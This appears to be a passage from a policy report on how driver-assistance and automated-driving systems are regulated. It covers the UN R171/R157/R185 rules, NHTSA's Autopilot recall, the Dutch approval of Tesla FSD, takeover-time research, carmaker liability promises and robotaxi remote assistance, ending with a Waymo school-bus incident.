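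Governments have nevertheless widened the rules. A first series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Its main purposes are to allow manoeuvres that the system starts by itself and to let manufacturers skip hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). A second series went forward for a vote in June 2026. At a January 2026 meeting of the UN working party on automated vehicles, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier version was safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, 2026). Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but feared that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring these systems too close to automated driving.

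GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) summarises a further proposal that would let manufacturers omit hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. At the working party's May meeting, France's expert said that this concept was meant only for the second series, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party then adopted an amended text and sent it for a vote in November 2026.

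### The Autopilot recall

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator investigates afterwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automated steering. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

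NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with software that drivers could use almost anywhere. Autopilot mainly checked attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, which a resting hand could supply. It also resisted small steering adjustments by the driver, which competitors' systems allowed, and NHTSA thought this discouraged drivers from staying involved. Participants in a study by George and colleagues likewise reported feeling less in control when steering forces opposed what they intended.

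In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, almost all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla stated in the recall notice that the controls on the steering feature might not be enough to prevent misuse, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a remote software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified the controls, added checks when drivers switched the feature on away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

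Tesla largely did not change where drivers could use Autopilot. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, this time into whether the recall had worked. It cited crashes in cars that had received the update and its own preliminary tests of those cars. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, as NHTSA pointed out, so that part mainly protected drivers who wanted to be careful.

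NHTSA's inquiry into the remedy was still open in October 2025, when the agency began another into Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. In January 2026 Tesla stopped fitting Autopilot's steering feature as standard to new cars in the United States and Canada, so whether the recall worked now matters mainly for cars already on the road. On 24 June 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent investigating agency, opened its own investigation after a Model 3, reportedly in self-driving mode, crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman, according to the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels.

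### Supervised Full Self-Driving in Europe

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The car steers, accelerates and brakes in towns and on motorways, while the driver watches the road and may take their hands off the wheel. According to Traficom, the Finnish authority, European rules already allowed hands-off assistance on motorways but required hands on the wheel for other systems that steer.

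UN Regulation No. 171 covers part of what the system does. *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, from heise online, explains that for the rest RDW relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which lets a country make an exception for technology that has no harmonised rules yet. Such an approval is provisional and at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other countries may recognise it, and the Commission can extend it to the whole Union after a vote by the member states.

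In its statement on the approval, RDW said that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily loses the use of the system. RDW also told Reuters that driver monitoring is stricter than in the American version and that it checks significant software updates in advance (*Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*, 2026). For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

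Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements and cited 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 test-track scenarios, according to Electrek (2026). RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, issued after a June debate in the Dutch parliament, reports that RDW added more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing. RDW also compared data from European test vehicles using the system with data from recent Teslas without it. By then, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

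RDW did not define "relevant incident". About five people die per billion vehicle kilometres on Dutch roads, so ordinary driving would produce no deaths in 24 million kilometres about nine times in ten. The comparison with test vehicles also does not show how owners behave after months of trouble-free use, the situation Victor and colleagues tried to imitate. RDW wrote in its approval statement that strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In the June explanation, it called the system "at least as safe" and did not explain the change.

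Officials in other countries also had doubts. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes emails in which a Swedish investigator was surprised that Tesla let the system exceed the speed limit. Under the original UN rules, a driver may choose to set a speed above the limit, but the manufacturer may not offer a standing margin above it. A Finnish official, Jukka Juhola, asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-off driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Finland has since recognised the approval.

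ETSC objects to the approval procedure as well as to the product. It wrote in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go beyond even the second series of UN amendments, which governments had not yet adopted. In June, in *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)* (2026), it urged transport ministers to recognise the approval only after somebody other than the manufacturer had answered its questions in public. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* adds that the member states' vote amounts to a major policy decision on assisted driving but takes place behind closed doors in a technical committee. This criticism has force, because an exception for one product can set the standard for the next. But RDW must protect manufacturers' commercially sensitive information, and it says it cannot always disclose the substance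 of its assessment.

By late November, twelve EU countries allowed the system, according to *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) on Tesla Mag, a site for Tesla enthusiasts. They have 28.6 per cent of the EU's population. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the population. Germany supports a quick decision and France has not announced a position, but adding both would bring the total to only 14 countries and 62.4 per cent. A country that recognised the Dutch approval may still vote against EU-wide approval.

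The committee has put the matter on its agenda for 15 December 2026, "with possible vote", after two meetings without a vote. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety-related changes. A rejection would also invalidate the national approvals, according to a Reuters report cited in *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). If the committee approves the system, someone will have to monitor its performance across 27 countries. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the data for countries that adopted its approval.

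### What a carmaker may call it

The approval has already led Tesla to rename its system, after regulators worried that the old name could mislead drivers. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reported that Tesla offered the change in October. By December the system was called "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

A system's name seems to affect what people think is safe to do while using it. In 2019 IIHS surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on the names of five assistance systems, without telling them the brand. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. The survey did not measure how people drive, and owners may learn what is safe by using a system every day.

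California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that it had always told customers they must supervise the car. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing first. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it dropped the suspension. Tesla went to court the same month to overturn the finding that its advertising was false.

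The California case took more than three years before the name changed. China's industry ministry acted more directly. In April 2025 it called in representatives of about 60 carmakers, a few weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using assisted driving shortly before the crash. The ministry told them not to advertise with terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving", to describe Level 2 systems as combined driver assistance, and not to test unfinished functions on customers. China has also been preparing a compulsory national standard for these systems, as its representative mentioned at the UN working party.

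A rule on names affects even people who have never opened a manual, but it does little for drivers whose trust comes from the car's performance. The drivers on Volvo's test track were not influenced by a misleading brand name, and they received accurate instructions about the system's limits.

### Is a warned driver responsible?

Manufacturers argue that a driver who has read the warnings, accepted the terms and still looks at a phone has made his own choice. The UN rules also leave responsibility with the driver. Manufacturers can add that all cars depend on drivers obeying rules, and that a company held responsible for every lapse might withhold features that help careful drivers. Drivers who expect the manufacturer to take the blame may also supervise less.

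Inattention in supervising drivers is predictable. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for rare failures, a task that people do badly. George and colleagues cite later research showing that passive monitoring lowers vigilance and slows reactions. Telling drivers to stay vigilant does not make them able to do so for hours. After Musk's 2016 remark that drivers tuned out Autopilot's alerts, Tesla could no longer treat a warning as a sufficient remedy.

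The argument for blaming the driver is strongest when the driver deliberately defeats a safeguard, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel. Few people would blame a manufacturer that had taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The argument is weakest when the driver does roughly what the warnings demand and still expects the car to brake. Most lapses probably fall in between, and the manufacturer's choices matter most in those cases, because it can warn drivers sooner, restrict the roads on which the system works, or make the steering easier to share. Regulation No. 171 already requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse. American courts have also divided the blame. In the 2025 Benavides case, for example, a Florida jury held both a distracted driver and Tesla responsible for a death.

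The manufacturer can also count drivers' lapses across its whole fleet, while each driver knows only about his own. In countries that apply the UN rules, the manufacturer must report every year how often its cars had to stop because the driver did not respond. If that number rises after a software update, the engineers have evidence that the update made drivers less attentive, and they can reverse it overnight.

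## What must a maker do when the driver is allowed to look away?

A Level 3 driver, unlike a Level 2 driver, does not have to supervise the car and may read a magazine at the wheel. The introduction to UN Regulation No. 171 explains that only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because such a system must handle without the driver's help the situations it can be expected to meet. The manufacturer must give the driver a fair chance to respond to a takeover request and build a car that stays safe if the driver does not.

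### From the takeover request to a standstill

The handover begins when the software detects a fault or a limit of its operational design domain. Some limits, such as the end of a motorway, can be mapped, so the car can ask the driver to take over well in advance. Others, such as heavy rain, mud on a sensor or missing lane markings at roadworks, may arise with little warning. The software has to detect that it is becoming unreliable while it can still drive safely, so its developer must set the limits with some margin.

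The car then issues the takeover request with lights, sounds or vibration. The driver looks up, puts down whatever he is holding, takes the wheel and finds the pedals. Working out what is happening around him usually takes longer, because he must check the mirrors, his speed and the reason for the request. Meanwhile the monitoring unit, which may come from a component supplier, checks for signs that he is ready, such as hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. If it detects them, the car transfers control to him. Otherwise the automation has to keep driving, and it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre when the time runs out.

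UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. The car should then brake at no more than about 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. If *v* is the speed, *t* the waiting time and *a* the rate of braking, the car travels

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

between the request and the standstill. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, that is 361 metres of waiting and 163 metres of braking.

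| Stage | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Car must have made the request more insistent (4 seconds) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Car may begin to stop by itself (10 seconds) | 167 m | 361 m |
| Car has stopped | 201 m, after 14 seconds | 524 m, after 19 seconds |

These figures assume that the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds, although it may slow down earlier.

If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry 250 metres ahead, it will reach the lorry in just under 7 seconds, before the driver's 10 seconds to take over have passed. The car must therefore brake or steer around the lorry by itself. Takeover requests work for limits the car can foresee. A manufacturer that relied on them in emergencies would in effect be selling a Level 2 system while telling drivers they could look away.

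### How quickly do people take over?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experimental groups ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They reacted faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Groups with longer average times also had larger differences between drivers.

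An average of 2.7 seconds, or 98 metres at 130 km/h, is well within a 10-second allowance, but the manufacturer has to plan for the slowest drivers, whose times an average doesn't show. Many of these experiments also took place in simulators, with participants who knew the researchers were studying automation and could expect to have to intervene. A commuter who has used the system every day for a year may be slower.

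The 2 to 26 seconds that Calvert and colleagues gave for takeovers matches the results of an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at motorway speed, with no hazard ahead and no deadline. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when they were reading. The slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds and was not reading, so distraction explains only part of the spread. Because nobody had to hurry, the times reflect the drivers' choice of pace as much as the time they needed. Even so, a driver who took 26 seconds at 130 km/h would still be preparing to take over after the car in the table had stopped.

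Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. In *Transitioning to Manual Driving Requires Additional Time after Automation Deactivation* (2018), Vogelpohl and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of heavily distracted drivers had switched the automation off within 7 to 8 seconds, but it took roughly 12 to 15 seconds for the same share to look at the mirror and the speedometer. At 130 km/h, a car travels some 180 metres in the intervening five seconds or so. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel could therefore transfer control to someone who does not know whether another vehicle is alongside.

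### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

Governments adopted Regulation No. 157 in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, which in practice restricted the system to motorway traffic jams. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

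The system must check that the driver is present, belted and available. If he leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, it must issue a takeover request. It can treat him as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. If these signs are missing, it must warn him at once and issue a takeover request if he does not react within 15 seconds.

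A driver who falls asleep and shows no further sign of activity could therefore travel for 30 seconds before the warning, another 15 before the request, and 10 more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover almost two kilometres in that time. Such an interval would be reckless in a Level 2 car and is acceptable here only because the system is doing the driving.

When a limit is predictable, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if nobody responds. When a limit is unexpected, the request must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The request must become more insistent within 4 seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. The car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre before the 10 seconds have passed only if the system or vehicle has a severe failure. According to the introduction to the regulation on the legal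 database Lexploria, the car must also suspend whatever the driver is doing on its built-in displays as soon as it issues the request. This does not stop a film on the driver's own phone.

The driver can override the system by steering, but the steering input must exceed a threshold set by the manufacturer, so that a knee bumping the wheel does not switch the automation off. The driver's braking also takes priority if it is harder than the system's. The system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. For example, if a driver wakes suddenly and steers sharply towards a lorry in the next lane, the car may resist him. That is probably what he would want if he were fully awake, but it means that engineers have decided in advance when to disregard him.

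The driver must normally also be in control of the steering to switch the system off. The manufacturer must therefore design the off switch, the steering threshold and the attention check to work together, even when the parts come from three suppliers.

### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle standards, voted for two nearly identical sets of rules on automated driving systems at Level 3 and above. They are UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement. Unlike Regulation No. 157, they are not limited to motorway-like roads. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers, mistakenly groups No. 157 with the driver-assistance rules. This could lead a manufacturer to overlook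 the only UN regulation under which it can already get a Level 3 lane-keeping system approved.

Under the 1958 agreement, whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea, an approval from one country is valid in the others that apply the regulation. Under the 1998 agreement, to which the United States, China and Canada belong, approval in one country does not give a car the right to be sold in another, and each government decides how to turn the text into domestic law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that parties are expected to begin incorporating all or part of a new global regulation, and must give written reasons if they find they cannot.

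Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them until 30 January 2027 to object. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object. An AFP report in The Korea Herald puts the number of parties at 62, so at least 13 would have to object. Rejection seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. A party may also accept the regulation but announce that it will not apply it from the first day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but under the formal notice No. 185 could not take effect that soon.

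The global regulation needed no such period. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted to establish it on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation binds no manufacturer until a government adopts it. In the United States, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in January, and in July it began consulting on new voluntary guidance, on which it will accept comments until July 2027. A carmaker selling the same Level 3 car in Germany and Nevada would need an authority's approval before the first sale in Germany, but would certify the car itself in the United States, where no federal standard covers the handover.

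China is preparing stricter rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the global regulation, with more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and stronger requirements on training and informing users to prevent misuse. China had already permitted two Level 3 models in December 2025, one from Changan for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand for certain Beijing roads at up to 80 km/h.

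#### What the new rules require for the handover

Both texts distinguish systems that need a fallback user from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a car that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it transfers control, and must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody is available or responds. A minimal risk manoeuvre should reach this state.

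Under proposed guidance to accompany the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the car must continuously show the user enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change of colour on the dashboard. The area where an engaged user must look is the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and the manufacturer may have to check one or several of these zones, depending on the situation. Regulation No. 171, by contrast, does not allow a manufacturer to count the dashboard as part of this area. A glance at the instruments is useful to someone about to resume driving, but it is poor evidence that they have seen the car in front.

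If a police officer signals to the car, a system with a fallback user may hand control to that person. The user then has to understand why he must take over and what the officer wants, possibly after half an hour of reading.

The European Commission's proposed guidance on testing says that manufacturers should test with people who represent the likely users, not only with engineers, and explain how many participants they chose and why. This addresses a weakness of testing with engineers, who know what a takeover request means and when to expect one. But the Commission removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on testing the fallback response itself, so an authority may have no fixed minimum for judging whether the manufacturer tested enough people.

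The new rules contain fewer fixed limits than Regulation No. 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) includes a session report in which Japan's representative explained that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. This helps with takeovers, because a fixed 10 seconds may be too long on a slow city street and too short for a driver who must put down a laptop at 130 km/h. But a fixed limit protects the driver when the manufacturer's judgement is poor, and an authority can easily check whether a car meets it.

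Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have already proposed changes, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. They would apply to these points of the handover:

| Point in the handover | Proposed change or clarification |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | A message telling the user to prepare does not start the handover |
| Warning | Light plus sound or vibration until the handover ends, and stronger signals if the user does not react as expected |
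| Films, games and similar activities that the car provides | Stop when the handover starts |
| Readiness | The user must be in a physical position to drive and have responded appropriately, instead of merely touching the wheel |
| Transfer | The car reduces its control gradually and may take it back if the vehicle becomes unsafe |
| Too little time, or no engaged user | The car brings itself to a mitigated risk condition |

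The proposers wrote that the adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. If a manufacturer may count from an early notice and an authority counts from the first alarm, they will disagree about how much time the driver had, and lawyers will dispute the same point after a crash. The proposal to stop films would restore part of what Regulation No. 157 already requires.

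None of these changes has been adopted. The working group that will consider them is due to first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. Manufacturers are likely to have Level 3 cars approved under No. 185 before then. They could follow the stricter proposals voluntarily. Those that did not would find it hard to explain why to an investigator, since five participants in the rule-making had described the problem in writing.

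The same group will consider whether a developer could obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. In a paper on the idea, the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency noted that this could avoid repeated assessments, but that companies might withhold information from one another and legal responsibility might be unclear. The handover would be particularly hard to assess separately, because a developer can show that its software issues a request in time, but whether a person notices depends on each car's seat, speakers, displays and camera. The paper suggests validating systems in vehicles, which seems indispensable for takeovers.

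### What carmakers have promised

Volvo Cars' chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. The promise exposed Volvo to little liability at the time because it had no such car on sale, and it still had none ten years later. Audi presented its A8 with a Level 3 traffic-jam system in 2017, but never activated it for customers and gave it up in 2020, when there were still no rules for approving it. Honda leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021.

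Mercedes-Benz went furthest. It obtained the first approval under Regulation No. 157 in December 2021 and began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in May 2022. The company said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving, but not when drivers neglected their own duties, for example by ignoring a takeover request.

The promise also covered only the conditions in which the system could be switched on. At first, Drive Pilot worked on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, in daylight and dry weather, behind another vehicle, and not in tunnels or roadworks. A later version worked at up to 95 km/h, in the right-hand lane and still behind another vehicle. A commuter might therefore be covered for only a few minutes of a journey and remain the responsible driver for the rest. These limits kept the manufacturer's potential liability affordable by excluding most conditions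 in which a serious crash was likely.

What happens just after the handover matters more for control. Suppose a driver takes the wheel 7 seconds after the request, and 3 seconds later he changes lanes into a motorcycle he had not noticed. The system was no longer driving, and the driver had answered the request as he should. Read literally, the carmaker's promise ended at the transfer, but Vogelpohl and colleagues' results suggest that many drivers have not yet looked in the mirror at that moment. A more useful promise would cover a short period after the transfer, unless the driver had been clearly reckless. A manufacturer could offer this at reasonable cost if its system checked the driver's gaze as well as his hands before handing over control.

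In January 2026 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class for the time being because demand was weak and the system was expensive to build. The company turned to a Level 2 system that works on many more roads. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis had shelved its own Level 3 system because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about what customers wanted. Stellantis said the technology was ready but the market was too small.

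A law firm's advisory in the National Law Review instead attributes some carmakers' withdrawal from Level 3 to liability risk, since a late takeover request or a failed response may expose both the manufacturer and the driver to claims. The firm names no carmaker and cites no evidence. The publicly reported reasons are cost and demand, though companies have little reason to publicize a fear of lawsuits. The two explanations also overlap, because a manufacturer that is liable for crashes needs more sensors, backup brakes and steering, and a narrower operational design domain, which make the car more expensive and the feature less useful.

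A Level 2 system costs less to build than a Level 3 system, works in more places and leaves the legal responsibility with the driver. If carmakers respond by selling more capable Level 2 systems, drivers may come to treat them as Level 3 without the 10 seconds to take over or the manufacturer's promise. The retreat from Level 3 may be temporary. Mercedes-Benz has said it still wants to offer a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 130 km/h by the end of the decade, and General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce "eyes-off" driving in 2028.

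### Can a distracted person be a dependable fallback?

Critics of Level 3 doubt that a driver can stop paying attention and still be ready to drive at short notice. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the organisation's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, repeats the objection to Level 2 that people are poor at supervising machines. That objection applies only partly to Level 3, because the driver need not monitor anything and has several seconds to respond. But a Level 3 driver is less attentive to the road than a Level 2 driver, and may not have driven manually for weeks.

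Manufacturers can reply that the car does not depend on the driver for its safety. When the software cannot continue, the driver can take over to keep the journey going, and if he does not respond, the car stops. On this view, a slow takeover delays the journey but does not make it less safe. The reply is sound in principle and agrees with the rules, but it holds only to the extent that the stop, known as the minimal risk manoeuvre, is itself safe.

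Under the original text of Regulation No. 157, the car slows down within its own lane and switches on its hazard lights. This may be safe in a traffic jam, where the vehicles behind are also crawling. On an open motorway at 130 km/h, a car that stops in a live lane becomes a stationary obstacle that other drivers' assistance systems may fail to recognise. Later amendments allow the car to change lanes during the manoeuvre, but a hard shoulder is not always available. In July 2026 the UN working group removed provisions about the choice of stopping place from its draft guidance on reporting failed manoeuvres. It postponed the question of how to treat a stop whose location contributed to a collision to the next phase of its work.

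Even if drivers rarely miss a takeover request, a large fleet can produce many automatic stops. Suppose that 100,000 cars each issue one request a day and 1 per cent of drivers miss the deadline. A thousand cars a day would then stop by themselves, some of them in moving traffic. If one such stop in 10,000 led to a crash, there would be a crash about every ten days. The driver and the automatic stop are also more likely to fail in the same conditions, such as fog, which makes it harder for the driver to understand the scene and for the car to find a safe place to stop. Multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would therefore underestimate how often both fail.

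A manufacturer therefore has to make the automatic stop safe in every condition in which it lets the driver look away, without relying on the driver to take over promptly. If it cannot show that the stop is safe in fog at 130 km/h, it should not allow the system to be used in those conditions. A company that achieves this everywhere in its operational design domain has done most of the work needed for Level 4, and the person in the driver's seat is then needed mainly to drive the parts of the journey outside that domain.

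## Who can step in when nobody in the vehicle is driving?

A Level 4 robotaxi on its way to a customer may be empty, but people can still intervene from elsewhere. Remote assistants answer questions the vehicle sends them. Some staff can order a vehicle to stop, and managers or regulators can take a whole fleet off the road. Only remote drivers take over the driving task from the automated driving system, steering and braking the vehicle over a mobile network.

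### What remote staff see and do

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on remote assistance. When its software finds a scene ambiguous, it sends a request to a pool of staff. An available agent with the right training answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds, then returns to the pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that agents do not continuously watch any vehicle and that the software can reject their advice.

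Waymo and six other companies described this work in letters to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in February and March 2026. Zoox's staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see what the car is about to do. Motional's staff see the surroundings but not the cabin. Aurora (2026) wrote that its trucks act on a specialist's suggestion only if they can do so safely, and the other companies gave similar assurances.

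Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, also allows remote driving. Tesla described it as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. An employee can take control only once the car has almost stopped, and can drive it at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its agents can prompt a stopped car to creep from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used this tool outside training.

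Remote staff also help after collisions. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, an agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Moving a car after a collision can cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

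By the time an agent's answer arrives, a moving car has covered a distance of

*d* = *v* × (*t*₁ + *h* + *t*₂)

where *v* is its speed, *t*₁ the time the images take to reach the agent, *h* the time the agent needs to understand them and respond, and *t*₂ the time the answer takes to return. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. If an agent needs 5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers 74 metres before it receives an answer from Michigan and 76 metres before it receives one from the Philippines. The agent's own time accounts for almost all of this, so avoiding collisions has to remain the car's job.

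Network delay matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because the driver sees hazards late and corrections take effect late. A total delay of half a second adds 7 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h, but only about 2 metres at Tesla's limit. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It raises the same concern about remote assistance, where the danger is smaller if the car is stationary and checks the road again before it moves.

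If the connection fails, Motional's cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and Waymo's keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Markey's office takes such stops as evidence that the vehicles rely on remote staff. The vehicles do need staff to get through some confusing places, but a car that can always stop safely by itself does not need them to avoid a crash. As at Level 3, safety then depends on how safe the stop is.

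### What the companies disclosed

On 4 February 2026, the day after Markey sent his questions, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Waymo later put the share at about half. These agents work for outside vendors under Waymo's supervision. They hold Philippine driving licences and receive training in local American road rules, while a team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. Aurora and Tesla use their own employees. The letters and later answers to Markey's staff give this picture:

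| Company | Where remote staff work | Most direct intervention | Delay on the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Gives advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Approves or suggests a manoeuvre | 0.10–0.14 s, at worst 0.5 s |
| Motional | Nevada | Suggests a path or tells the car to stop | 0.3 s to staff, 0.08 s back |
| Nuro | United States | Gives limited, structured input | 0.2 s |
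| Tesla | Texas, California | Drives the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Suggests a path; can move a stopped car at 2 mph | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Suggests a path | At worst 0.33 s |

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo treated the number as a trade secret and called it immaterial because its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now, which does not show how many requests its vehicles made.

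Waymo's staffing limits how much help its remote agents can give each trip. In February it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and its cars made 400,000 trips a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per trip even if they never pause. That is too little time for them to be secretly driving the cars, as some critics suspect, but enough to answer ten questions per trip at ten seconds each.

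An average also doesn't show sudden peaks. If 700 cars send a question at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents need five minutes to clear the queue. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights and robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that a spike in confirmation requests had delayed some answers.

Waymo also pointed to a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance follows the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but the consortium is an industry body, and Aurora wrote that it had led the work on defining remote assistance.

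### The school bus in Austin

When American school buses stop in the road to pick up children, they flash red lights and extend stop signs. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that passed buses stopped this way. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software update that it said it had installed in November.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. While other cars drove past, the Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally. Nobody was hurt.

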